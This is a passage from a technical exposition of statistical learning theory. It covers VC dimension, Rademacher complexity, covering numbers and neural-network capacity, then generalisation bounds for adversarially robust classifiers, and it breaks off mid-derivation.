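A half-space classifier outputs +1 on one side of a hyperplane (a line in the plane, for example) and −1 on the other. In d dimensions, the VC dimension of this class is d + 1. The proof follows the lecture notes of Zhang (2019), *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) Theory*. Appending a coordinate equal to 1 to every input turns the classifier into the sign of w·x, with d + 1 weights. The origin and the d unit vectors then become d + 1 linearly independent inputs. Weights can be chosen to give these inputs any scores, and therefore any labels.

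This is impossible with d + 2 inputs. They must be linearly dependent, so some numbers αᵢ, at least one of them positive, make the sum of αᵢxᵢ zero. No w can give the label +1 to the inputs with positive αᵢ and −1 to the rest. If one did, no term αᵢ w·xᵢ would be negative and at least one would be positive, so their sum would be positive, but the sum is w·0 = 0.

For half-spaces the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, but this isn't true of every class. The classifiers sign(sin(ax)) have one parameter and infinite VC dimension, because some value of a gives any chosen labels to any finite number of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. That value is π times the sum of 1 and the reciprocals of the points labelled −1. For example, to label 0.1 as −1 and 0.01 as +1, a is 11π. The sine of 1.1π is negative and the sine of 0.11π is positive, as required. In *Benign interpolation and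 Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) use this class to argue that a parameter count is only one of many descriptions of a class and need not reflect its capacity.

### Sauer's lemma and sample size

A class of VC dimension d can produce all labelings of some set of d points. Sauer's lemma limits what it can do with more:

$$G_F(n)\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}$$

With dimension 3 and 10 points, the bound is 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176, out of 1,024 possible labelings. With 100 points, it is 166,751, out of about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Once there are more than d points, the bound grows like a power of n instead of doubling with each new point.

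Blum and Sharma (2025) prove the bound in *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design* by removing one point at a time. With the last of the 10 points set aside, the same lemma for fewer points shows that F gives the other nine at most 130 labelings. Some of these extend to the tenth point in both ways, so they must be counted a second time. If the labelings that extend both ways shattered three points, F would shatter those three together with the tenth, which is impossible because F has dimension 3. They therefore have dimension at most 2, so there are at most 46 of them, and the total is at most 130 + 46 = 176. The bound cannot be improved in general, because intervals, which have dimension 2, reach their bound of 56 labelings on 10 points.

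A class with two labels is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Learnable means that, whatever the data distribution, enough examples allow a learner to come as close as desired to the best member of the class with high probability. Blum and Sharma give a sufficient number of examples for the case where some member of F labels everything correctly:

$$n=\frac{8}{\eta}\Big(d\ln\frac{16}{\eta}+\ln\frac{2}{p}\Big)$$

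With this many examples, every classifier in F that fits them all has an error rate of at most η, with probability at least 1 − p. For half-planes (d = 3), the formula gives 1,514 examples for an error rate of at most 10% with probability at least 95%.

Any learner needs more examples as d grows. *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, a textbook chapter, proves this by placing equal probability on d shattered points and choosing their labels by coin flips. After d/2 examples, a learner has seen at most half of the points and can only guess the labels of the others, so its expected error rate is at least 1/4.

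### The dual VC dimension

A classifier class can be written as a table with one row for each classifier, one column for each input, and the classifier's output in each cell. The VC dimension is the largest number of columns in which the rows contain every possible pattern of outputs. *Primal and Dual Combinatorial Dimensions* (Kleer and Simon, 2021) obtains the dual VC dimension by exchanging rows and columns. It is the largest number of classifiers for which every combination of outputs occurs at some input.

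Two overlapping intervals give all four combinations, since a point can lie in both, in neither, or in either one alone. Three intervals have six endpoints, which cut the line into at most seven pieces, too few for all eight combinations. The dual dimension of intervals is therefore 2. Half-planes also have dual dimension 2, because three lines cut the plane into at most seven regions.

The mathematician Patrice Assouad proved in 1983 that the dual dimension d* can be at most exponentially larger than d:

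$$d^{*}\;\le\;2^{\,d+1}-1$$

*Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) sketches a short proof. Suppose that 2^(d+1) classifiers in F produced every combination of outputs as the input varied. Each classifier can have its own binary number of d + 1 digits. For each digit position, some input gets the output 1 from exactly the classifiers with a 1 in that position. On these d + 1 inputs, each classifier's outputs are the digits of its own number, so every labeling occurs. F would then shatter d + 1 inputs, which contradicts its VC dimension of d.

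Three classifiers on eight inputs reach the bound when each input produces a different combination of outputs. Their dual dimension is 3, but their VC dimension is only 1, because shattering two inputs takes four classifiers.

| Class | VC dimension | Dual VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 | 1 |
| Intervals | 2 | 2 |
| Half-planes | 3 | 2 |
| Half-spaces in d dimensions | d + 1 | d |
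| Three classifiers, eight inputs | 1 | 3 |
| sign(sin(ax)) | infinite | infinite |

The last row follows from Assouad's result because one dimension is finite exactly when the other is, as *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (2026) points out. *Dual VC Dimension Obstructs Sample Compression by Embeddings* (Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues, 2024) shows that extremal classes, a well-structured family, have dual dimension at most 2d + 1, so the exponential gap does not occur for them.

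The dual dimension is useful for algorithms that combine several classifiers, since it limits how many ways a given set of classifiers can agree and disagree. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) uses it this way. Assouad's bound holds for labels but not for real-valued scores. For example, Kleer and Simon construct a class of scores whose pseudo-dimension, an analogue of the VC dimension, is 1 and whose dual pseudo-dimension is infinite.

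### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension depends on the hardest set of points anywhere in the input space, even if the data never contain such points. Empirical Rademacher complexity describes the class on the sample at hand. Give each input xᵢ an independent random sign σᵢ, equally likely to be +1 or −1. Then

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(F)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big]$$

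For classifiers that output +1 or −1, the average inside the brackets is the share of signs that f matches minus the share it misses. For each draw of the signs, the supremum is the largest such difference over all classifiers in the class.

If F contains a single function, there is no choice to make. Each sign has mean zero, so the complexity is 0. If F can produce every sign pattern on the sample, some member always matches all the signs, and the complexity is 1. Thresholds on two points are in between. They match three of the four patterns perfectly, and on the fourth they match one sign and miss the other, which scores 0. The complexity is therefore 3/4. On three points it is 2/3, and it tends to zero as the sample grows. (Some definitions, including Zhao's, take the absolute value of the average, and a single function can then have a small positive complexity.)

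For linear functions f(x) = w·x, a short calculation gives a bound. Suppose that the weights have Euclidean length at most B and the inputs at most R. (R is a length here, not the risk R(f).) For given signs, the best w points in the same direction as the sum of σᵢxᵢ and has length B, so

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(F)=\frac{B}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i}\sigma_i x_i\Big\|\;\le\;\frac{B}{n}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i}\sigma_i x_i\Big\|^2}=\frac{B}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}\;\le\;\frac{BR}{\sqrt n}$$

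The first inequality holds because the mean of a quantity never exceeds the root of its mean square. Expanding the square then leaves only the squared lengths, because the products of different inputs carry a factor σᵢσⱼ, which averages to zero. The number of dimensions does not appear in the result, whereas the VC dimension of half-spaces grows with the number of dimensions.

Rademacher complexity leads directly to a generalisation bound, which limits how far the risk can exceed the empirical risk. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − p, every f in F satisfies

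$$R(f)\;\le\;\hat R(f)+2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\ell\circ F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{2n}}$$

where ℓ∘F is the class of losses, with one function (x, y) ↦ ℓ(f(x), y) for each f. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, state a two-sided version without the explicit constant. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, give the constant for the 0–1 loss. In their version the factor 2 is missing, because the 0–1 losses have half the complexity of the classifiers themselves.

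The bound must hold for every f in F at once, because training selects f using the sample. The random signs come from the proof, which replaces the unknown risk with the average loss on a second sample of the same size. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping the i-th example of one with the i-th example of the other leaves all probabilities unchanged and only reverses the sign of the pair's contribution to the difference between the two averages. Each swap can therefore be decided by a coin flip, which turns the difference into a sum with random signs.

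The ρ-margin loss from Zhong's bounds has a slope of at most 1/ρ. For linear classifiers, the losses therefore have a complexity of at most BR/(ρ√n), by a standard result called the contraction lemma. With B = 5, R = ρ = 1, 10,000 examples and p = 0.05, the complexity term is 0.10 and the last term is 0.04. The margin loss is never lower than the 0–1 loss, so the true error rate is at most about 14 percentage points above the average margin loss on the sample.

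### Covering numbers

The covering number of F at distance η is the smallest number of functions such that every member of F is within η of at least one of them. For example, the functions ax, where the slope a and the input x both lie between 0 and 1, form an infinite class. Two of these functions never differ by more than the difference in their slopes, so the five functions with slopes 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover the class to within 0.1. No four functions can do this, so the covering number at η = 0.1 is 5.

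For N fixed functions with losses between 0 and 1, the risk and the empirical risk all lie within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N)+\ln(1/p)}{2n}}$$

of each other with probability at least 1 − p. If the loss changes smoothly with the score, moving from these functions to the whole class adds an error proportional to η. N matters only through its logarithm. With 10,000 examples and p = 0.05, the expression is 0.023 for a thousand functions and 0.030 for a million.

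A covering number also depends on the distance used between functions. The distance on the sample is the root mean square of the differences at x₁, …, xₙ, while the uniform distance is the largest difference anywhere in the input space. Thresholds have no finite cover at a uniform distance of 0.4, because any two different thresholds disagree completely at the points between them, so no function lies within 0.4 of both. On a sample of n points, however, thresholds produce only n + 1 labelings, so n + 1 functions cover the class at distance zero.

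For ordinary data, two functions only need to be close on the sample, but an adversary moves inputs to points where functions that agree on the sample may differ. For this reason, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, list adversarial training among the settings that call for uniform bounds.

### Measures for neural networks

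The simplest measure of a network's capacity is its number of parameters, s. If every parameter lies in a bounded range, a fine enough grid of parameter values gives a uniform cover whose size is on the order of η^(−s), so the logarithm of the size is roughly proportional to s. The VC dimension also grows with s. For networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLU, Deng and colleagues cite an upper bound of order sL log s and a lower bound of order sL log(s/L), where L is the number of layers.

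Counting parameters overstates the capacity, because different parameters can give the same function. For example, doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU unit and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, as does swapping two units in a layer. Deng and colleagues prove that accounting for these symmetries lowers the exponent from s to s − h for a fully connected network with h hidden units, and that no smaller exponent is possible. The correction is small in typical networks. For a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, the exponent falls from 78,601, the number of parameters, to 78,501.

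The size of a class can be measured by the norms of the network's weights, which need not grow with the size of the network. The bound BR/√n for linear functions uses this kind of measure. For deep networks, a common choice is the product of the layers' spectral norms. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

This product is also an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest K for which

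$$|f(x)-f(x')|\;\le\;K\,\|x-x'\|$$

for all pairs of inputs. Each layer stretches distances by at most its spectral norm, and ReLU units never increase them. The bound can be very loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together leave positive inputs unchanged and never increase a distance. With ten such pairs, the product exceeds a million while the true constant is still 1.

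A limit on the Lipschitz constant restricts how much a small change in the input can change the score, which makes it attractive for robustness, but it does not by itself prevent memorisation. If all the training inputs are at least 2/K apart, then for each way of assigning the scores +1 and −1 to them, some function with Lipschitz constant at most K fits those scores. The class of all functions with Lipschitz constant at most K and scores between −1 and +1 therefore has a Rademacher complexity of 1 on that sample.

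### Networks that fit random labels

The main objection to these measures comes from an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained standard networks on them without changing the training settings. The table shows results without data augmentation or weight decay, two common ways of limiting overfitting. All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

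| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

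Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n distinct inputs in d dimensions. Their construction projects the inputs onto a direction in which they all have different values, then sorts them by value. Each input gets its own hidden unit, which is active on that input and later ones but zero on earlier ones. Choosing the outgoing weights in the same order then sets each input's score without changing the earlier scores. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, this takes 103,072 parameters.

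If a class can fit nearly every labeling of the sample, its Rademacher complexity is close to 1. The generalisation bound then allows an error rate of 100%, which no classifier can exceed, so the bound is called vacuous. Any bound that depends only on the architecture, the inputs and the number of examples has a related problem, because its value is the same for true and random labels. On random labels, the small Inception network has a gap of about 90 percentage points between training and test error, so a valid bound on the gap must be at least that large. The same bound applies to the true labels, so it cannot explain why the gap there is only 14 points.

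Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the experiment rules out one possible defence, that gradient training reaches only a small part of the class and the effective capacity is therefore much lower than the architecture suggests. They point out that the same training procedure also found functions that fit the random labels. Explicit regularisation does not explain the results either. Switching on augmentation and weight decay raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain but much smaller than the difference between learning and memorising.

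None of this contradicts the theorems, because a small capacity is necessary for a guarantee that covers every distribution, but a rich class can still do well on a particular distribution. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) notes that, for any given problem, low capacity can be sufficient for generalisation without being necessary.

### Bounds that depend on the trained network

Norms and margins can avoid the objection because they describe the trained network. One can divide a rich class into nested classes with increasing norm limits and apply the bound for the smallest class that contains the trained network, though the bound then holds with slightly less confidence. Networks that fit random labels may need larger weights or have smaller margins, so the bound can be looser for them than for networks that learned a real pattern. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based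 Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes a bound in which the gap depends on the ratio of a norm-based complexity to the margin, so doubling all the scores does not by itself tighten the bound.

According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), norm-based bounds are generally vacuous and sometimes correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network with a better bound may do worse on new data. Products of spectral norms are one source of looseness, as the example of the ten pairs of layers suggests. Another is that a large part of the final weights may be their random initial values. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) therefore measures how far the weights have moved from those values.

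PAC-Bayes bounds have had more success. They compare a distribution P over classifiers, fixed before seeing the data, with a distribution Q chosen afterwards. In the version that Zhao gives, for any fixed γ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − p,

$$R(Q)\;\le\;\frac{\hat R(Q)}{\gamma}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(1/p)}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)\,n}$$

Here R(Q) is the expected error rate of a classifier drawn from Q, so the bound applies to a mixture rather than a single network. The KL divergence measures how far Q has moved from P. If Q has an empirical error rate of 3%, the divergence is 5,000, and there are 50,000 examples, then with γ = 1/2 and p = 0.05 the bound is 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.26, which is loose but still informative. Zhao reports that such bounds have given non-vacuous guarantees for networks on the scale of MNIST.

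Other recent bounds use more information about the data. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives a bound that depends on both the trained network and the sample, with an exponentially tighter rate than norm-product bounds. Information-theoretic bounds also tend to be non-vacuous, but *Bound to Disagree* notes that they either hold only on average or concern a second set of n examples rather than the true risk.

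Another explanation is that the training algorithm favours simple functions. Zhang and colleagues show that, among the linear functions that fit the data perfectly, stochastic gradient descent finds one with a small norm, and many researchers suspect a similar preference in deep networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation. The bound BR/√n is smaller when the norm is low, but it applies to the class of all functions with that norm, and noisy labels limit how small any such bound can be. If even the best possible classifier errs on 10% of new examples, a classifier that fits its training sample perfectly has a gap of at least 10 percentage points, however large the sample, and a bound that covers the whole class must allow for that gap.

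## How do perturbed inputs change these measures?

The bounds in the last section relate a classifier's ordinary risk to its average loss on the sample. Adversarial training instead lowers the adversarial empirical risk, which can be a poor predictor of performance on new data. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite a network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues that correctly classified about 96% of attacked CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% of attacked test images. To bound this gap, we need to measure the capacity of a different class of functions.

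### The adversarial loss class

For each classifier f, define its worst-case loss as

$$\tilde\ell_f(x,y)=\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)$$

This is an ordinary function of a clean example, so the earlier generalisation bound applies to it under the same conditions:

$$R_\varepsilon(f)\;\le\;\hat R_\varepsilon(f)+2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\tilde\ell\circ F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{2n}}$$

The adversarial loss class ℓ̃∘F contains one worst-case loss for each classifier in F. Its capacity can differ from that of F, because classifiers that agree on the whole sample may have different worst-case losses. Suppose two thresholds lie between the same two sample points, one 0.05 from its nearest sample point and the other 0.5 from its nearest. They label the sample identically, but an adversary with a budget of 0.1 can fool only the first.

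### Adversarial VC dimension

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, defined the adversarial VC dimension as the VC dimension of a class after the adversary has corrupted it. A labelled example is safe for a classifier if no change within the budget causes an error, and fooled otherwise. A class F shatters a set of labelled examples if every split of the set into safe and fooled examples occurs for some classifier in F. The adversarial VC dimension is the size of the largest set that F shatters, and it equals the ordinary VC dimension when the budget is zero. The paper showed that the usual upper bounds on the number of examples needed for learning still hold when this dimension replaces the ordinary one.

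They also proved that half-spaces in d dimensions keep their dimension of d + 1 when a norm limits the adversary. A small change to the earlier proof for half-spaces shows why. For the classifier sign(w·x + b), the adversary can lower the margin y(w·x + b) by up to t, which depends on w and the budget ε but not on x. Under the maximum norm, t = ε‖w‖₁. An example is safe when its margin mᵢ exceeds t.

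Take any d + 2 labelled examples. The vectors yᵢ(xᵢ, 1) have only d + 1 coordinates, so they are linearly dependent. Some numbers αᵢ, not all zero, therefore make the sum of αᵢmᵢ zero for every w and b. If the αᵢ add up to a negative number, reverse all their signs. Now suppose some classifier made exactly the examples with positive αᵢ safe. No term αᵢ(mᵢ − t) would be negative and at least one would be positive, so

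$$\sum_i\alpha_i m_i\;>\;t\sum_i\alpha_i\;\ge\;0$$

But the left side is zero, so no half-space produces this division. For the other direction, half-spaces can shatter the set containing the origin and d points far out along the axes. When the points are farther apart, smaller weights can separate them, so the adversary can change the margins less.

In other classes the dimension can fall or rise. It falls if the adversary is so strong that most classifiers become equally bad. Let the inputs be the ten points 0, 1, …, 9 and F contain all 1,024 ways of labelling them, so that the VC dimension is 10. With a budget of 9, the adversary can move any input to any other. A classifier that uses both labels then fails on every example, so only the two constant classifiers are ever right. Every classifier therefore gets two examples with the same label both right or both wrong, and none gets two examples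 with different labels both right. No pair of examples can be shattered, so the adversarial dimension is 1.

The dimension rises if the classifiers make their errors only at points that appear as perturbed inputs and never as original ones. One example has a perturbation budget of 1 and four classifiers that output +1 almost everywhere.

| Classifier | Outputs −1 only at | Input 0, label +1 | Input 10, label +1 |
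|---|---|---|---|
| A | nowhere | safe | safe |
| B | 0.2 | fooled | safe |
| C | 10.2 | safe | fooled |
| D | 0.4 and 10.4 | fooled | fooled |

The VC dimension is 1, because shattering two points would require two classifiers that both output −1 at the first point, and no two of these classifiers output −1 at the same point. The adversarial dimension is 2, because all four combinations of safe and fooled occur. With m inputs far apart and a classifier for each of the 2^m combinations, the VC dimension is still 1 while the adversarial dimension is m. Raman and colleagues credit Montasser and colleagues (2019) with showing that this gap can be arbitrarily large. This result also matters for whether proper learners can succeed.

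To test whether the gap depends on isolated error points, Raman and colleagues consider a weaker adversary that draws a random change from a norm ball. They count a classifier as fooled on an input only if more than a fixed share of the changes cause an error. Each classifier in their construction errs on regions with positive volume, and the gap can still be arbitrarily large, even for classes of VC dimension at most 1.

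### A limited number of changes

A bound in terms of the ordinary VC dimension is possible if the adversary has few options. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, let the adversary replace each input with one of at most k alternatives, which the learner knows during training. The alternatives need not be close to the original input.

For single classifiers, Sauer's lemma gives a bound directly. The worst-case losses on n examples depend only on the labels that a classifier gives to the nk altered inputs. If F has VC dimension d and shatters n examples in the adversarial sense, then

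$$2^n\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{nk}{i}$$

The left side doubles with each new example, while the right side grows only like a power of nk, so the adversarial dimension is at most of order d log k. For d = 3, the inequality allows at most 32 examples when k is 100 and at most 75 when k is a million. The logarithm is necessary in general, because the construction with m inputs needs 2^(m−1) error points around each input and so has adversarial dimension 1 + log₂ k.

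Attias and colleagues prove their bound for mixtures of classifiers, the strategies that guarantee the classifier player the game value. To come within η of that value with probability at least 1 − p, a learner needs a number of examples of order

$$\frac{1}{\eta^2}\Big(k\log(k)\,d+\log\frac1p\Big)$$

An earlier bound by Feige, Mansour and Schapire was of order (1/η⁴) log(|F|/p), which is infinite for an infinite class. The new bound has a factor k in addition to the logarithm. Its proof bounds the Rademacher complexity of a maximum of k functions. Counting labels is no longer enough for this step because each function is an average over the mixture.

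Neither bound is informative for a norm ball of real-valued inputs, where k is infinite. Rounding to 8-bit pixel values makes k finite but does not help much. With a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so k is up to 17^3072 and its binary logarithm is about 12,600. The bound for single classifiers is then more than 12,000 times the VC dimension, and the bound with the factor k is far too large to be useful. Both bounds are derived as if the altered inputs were unrelated points, although most classifiers give nearby images the same label.

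### Linear classifiers and the dimension of the input

For linear classifiers under the maximum norm, Yin and colleagues insert the worst-case margin, y w·x − ε‖w‖₁, into the definition of Rademacher complexity, which gives

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{w}\Big(w\cdot\sum_i\sigma_i y_i x_i\;-\;\varepsilon\|w\|_1\sum_i\sigma_i\Big)\Big]$$

The first term alone gives the ordinary complexity, because multiplying a random sign by a fixed label leaves its distribution unchanged. The second comes from the attack. For a fixed w it averages to zero, but the supremum picks w after seeing the signs. If the signs add up to a negative number, a large ‖w‖₁ raises the total, and if they add up to a positive number, a small ‖w‖₁ limits the loss. The sum of n random signs has an average size of at most √n. If W₁ is the largest value of ‖w‖₁ in the class, the attack therefore adds at most

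$$\frac{\varepsilon W_1}{\sqrt n}$$

For a class defined by a norm limit, the attack never lowers the complexity. To see this, pair each draw of signs with its exact reverse, and use w for one and −w for the other. The two penalties cancel, and the data terms add up as they do without an attack. Yin and colleagues also prove that the adversarial complexity is at least a constant times εW₁/√n, so the extra term is real. (A formula in their printed proof is too large when the penalty outweighs the data, but the result survives with a smaller constant.)

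The dimension d affects the extra term through W₁. A weight vector of Euclidean length B whose d entries all have size B/√d has ‖w‖₁ = B√d. The extra term is then εB√d/√n, whereas the ordinary bound BR/√n does not depend on d. If the class instead limits ‖w‖₁ to W, the extra term is εW/√n in any dimension.

The table adds an attack with ε = 0.03 to the earlier numerical example, which used B = 5, R = ρ = 1, 10,000 examples and p = 0.05. The bound on the excess in that example was about 0.14. The table's last column shows how far the adversarial error rate can exceed the average worst-case margin loss on the sample.

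| Limit on the weights | Input values | Extra complexity | Bound on the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length at most 5 | 784 | 0.042 | 0.22 |
| Euclidean length at most 5 | 3,136 | 0.084 | 0.31 |
| Euclidean length at most 5 | 150,000 | 0.58 | 1.30 (vacuous) |
| ‖w‖₁ at most 5 | any number | 0.0015 | 0.14 |

Most of the classifiers responsible for the extra term are fragile. With 784 inputs and evenly spread weights, ‖w‖₁ is 140 and the attack removes 4.2 from a margin that cannot exceed 5. A limit on ‖w‖₁ excludes such classifiers, though it may also exclude useful ones that combine many weak features.

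Growth with dimension is a result of measuring the budget and the weights in norms that do not match. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) give the general rule, which Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, restates. Let the budget limit the a-norm of the change, and let W limit the b-norm of the weights, where the a-norm of a vector is the a-th root of the sum of its absolute entries raised to the power a. The attack adds at most

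$$\frac{\varepsilon W}{\sqrt n}\,\max\big(d^{\,1-1/a-1/b},\,1\big)$$

When the perturbation budget is measured in the maximum norm, 1/a is zero, so measuring the weights in the Euclidean norm (b = 2) gives a factor of √d. If the budget is also measured in the Euclidean norm, the exponent of d is zero and the factor is 1.

Yin and colleagues tested the effect of dimension on MNIST with 1,000 training images. They raised the dimension from 784 to 3,136 by replacing every pixel of value v with four pixels of value v/2, which preserves the Euclidean length of the image. This widened the gap between training and test error under attack. An increase in ‖w‖₁ explains much of the change. A linear classifier gives the enlarged image the same score if each of the four copies gets half of the old weight, but this doubles ‖w‖₁ and therefore the damage from the same ε. The experiment also confirmed that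 an L1 penalty on the weights narrows the gap, both for linear classifiers and for a four-layer network.

### Covering a class of maxima

Deep networks have no formula for the worst point, and the standard proofs don't work for them. A covering argument usually goes through a network layer by layer, taking the first layer's outputs on the sample as fixed, approximating what the second layer can do with them, and so on up the network. But the worst point depends on the whole network, so a change to the last layer also changes the inputs to the first. Two very similar networks can have their worst points at opposite ends of the range the budget allows, as the functions 0.1x and −0.1x do around x = 0.

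Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, solve the problem by comparing two networks at a single point. Let h₁ and h₂ be their losses as functions of the altered input, and suppose that h₁ has the higher maximum, at x̄. Then

$$\max_{x'}h_1(x')-\max_{x'}h_2(x')\;\le\;h_1(\bar x)-h_2(\bar x)$$

because the maximum of h₂ is at least its value at x̄. In the example, both maxima are 0.1ε and their difference is zero, while the functions differ by 0.2ε at x̄ = ε. If two networks are close at every point the adversary can reach, their worst-case losses are therefore close as well.

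The point x̄ changes from one pair of networks to the next, so closeness on the sample is not enough. Xiao and colleagues cover the weight matrices themselves, since networks with similar matrices have similar outputs at every input of limited length. For two labels, ReLU units, a loss with slope at most 1 and a Euclidean budget, they obtain

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\tilde\ell\circ F)\;\le\;\frac{24}{\sqrt n}\,(R+\varepsilon)\,\sqrt{s\ln(3L)}\;\prod_{j=1}^{L}M_j$$

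Here L is the number of layers, s the number of weights, R the largest length of an input, and M_j a limit on the square root of the sum of squared weights in layer j. For the maximum norm, the bound gains a factor of √d, and R becomes the largest absolute pixel value. Yin and colleagues had already shown that some growth with √d is unavoidable in this case if the class limits only the product of the layers' spectral norms.

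The bound is far too large to use. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output has 78,500 weights without biases. Even with R + ε = 1 and both M_j equal to 1, the right side falls below 1 only after 81 million examples. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (R + ε)∏M_j/√n for some activation function and data set. Any bound of this kind must therefore depend on the norms and the budget, but it remains open whether it must also depend on the number of weights. For clean data, that dependence is unnecessary, since Golowich and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the depth and the norms but not the width.

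Xiao and colleagues compared the theory with gaps measured on VGG networks, a family of convolutional networks. The table gives the results for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255.

| Training | Test condition | Training error | Test error | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| Ordinary | under attack | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial | clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
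| Adversarial | under attack | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |

The computed bounds for these networks exceed 10⁹, while no gap can exceed 100 points. Xiao and colleagues still use the bound to explain why some gaps are larger than others. Adversarially trained networks consistently had a larger product of weight norms relative to their margins, which fits their larger gap on clean data, and the attack adds terms to the bound that depend on ε. This explanation assumes that each gap is proportional to its bound, which is a strong assumption when the two differ by so many orders of magnitude. An experiment with weight decay supports the explanation more directly. Stronger decay reduced both the norms and the gap, but it also made the training data harder to fit, and training failed at a coefficient of 0.01.

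Earlier work avoided the maximum by replacing the worst-case loss with a surrogate, an upper bound that is easier to analyse. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues used this approach to derive a bound that does not explicitly grow with dimension when the first layer's weights have a limited L1 norm. Xiao and colleagues object that this does not bound the gap between training and test error under attack. Yin and colleagues' result still bounds the adversarial risk by the surrogate's training loss plus a capacity term, but the guarantee is weak if the surrogate is much larger than the true worst-case loss.

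Uniform covers are a second way to handle deep networks. By the comparison at x̄, a cover of the classifiers that holds at every reachable input also covers their worst-case losses, up to a factor for the slope of the loss. One candidate is the cover of Deng and colleagues, which has exponent s − h, where s now includes biases and h is the number of hidden units. They also divide its size by G, the number of ways to reorder the units within their layers, and extend the result to convolutional and residual networks. Dividing by G barely changes capacity bounds, because they use the logarithm of the cover's size. For the small network with biases, which has 100 hidden units and so 100! orderings, ln G is 364, while (s − h) ln(1/η) is about 361,500 at η = 0.01. Since no smaller exponent is possible, better uniform covers cannot bring the bound close to the measured gaps.

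In this approach the attack makes little difference. The attack budget only enlarges the region of inputs that the cover must handle, and if that region already includes every possible image, the cover is the same with or without an adversary.

### Higher complexity or only a shift?

Chu goes further and argues that, for linear models, perturbations shift the losses without making the class more complex. This is compatible with the extra term εW₁/√n, which Chu also derives, because the two results concern different measures. Chu's concave complexity describes how fast the losses in a class can rise as an input moves away from a sample point. For a linear classifier, the attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ at every input, and subtracting a constant from a function does not change how fast it rises.

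Rademacher complexity depends on how the classifiers in a class differ from one another, and an attack can add to those differences because it reduces a linear classifier's margin by ε‖w‖₁, which varies between classifiers. For example, a class might contain only a linear classifier on MNIST and a copy with an additional weight of 10 on a corner pixel that is blank in every training image. The two give identical scores on the sample, so the ordinary complexity is zero. Under an attack with ε = 0.1, the copy loses 1 more from its margin than the original does. The two classifiers then correlate differently with random signs, and the complexity rises to about 0.4/√n, or 0.004 for 10,000 images. If both had the same ‖w‖₁, the attack would shift them equally and the complexity would stay at zero.

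The VC dimension of half-spaces does not change under attack because the shift is the same for every example, a fact the proof used. This is consistent with an extra Rademacher term that grows with √d, because a VC dimension of d + 1 already gives an error bound of roughly √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor, without any attack. On clean data, the norm-based bound avoids this dependence on d, but it loses that advantage when the adversary uses the maximum norm.

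In a network, the damage from an attack also varies from input to input. Chu therefore considers the class of increases, Δ_f(x, y) = ℓ̃_f(x, y) − ℓ_f(x, y), and shows that

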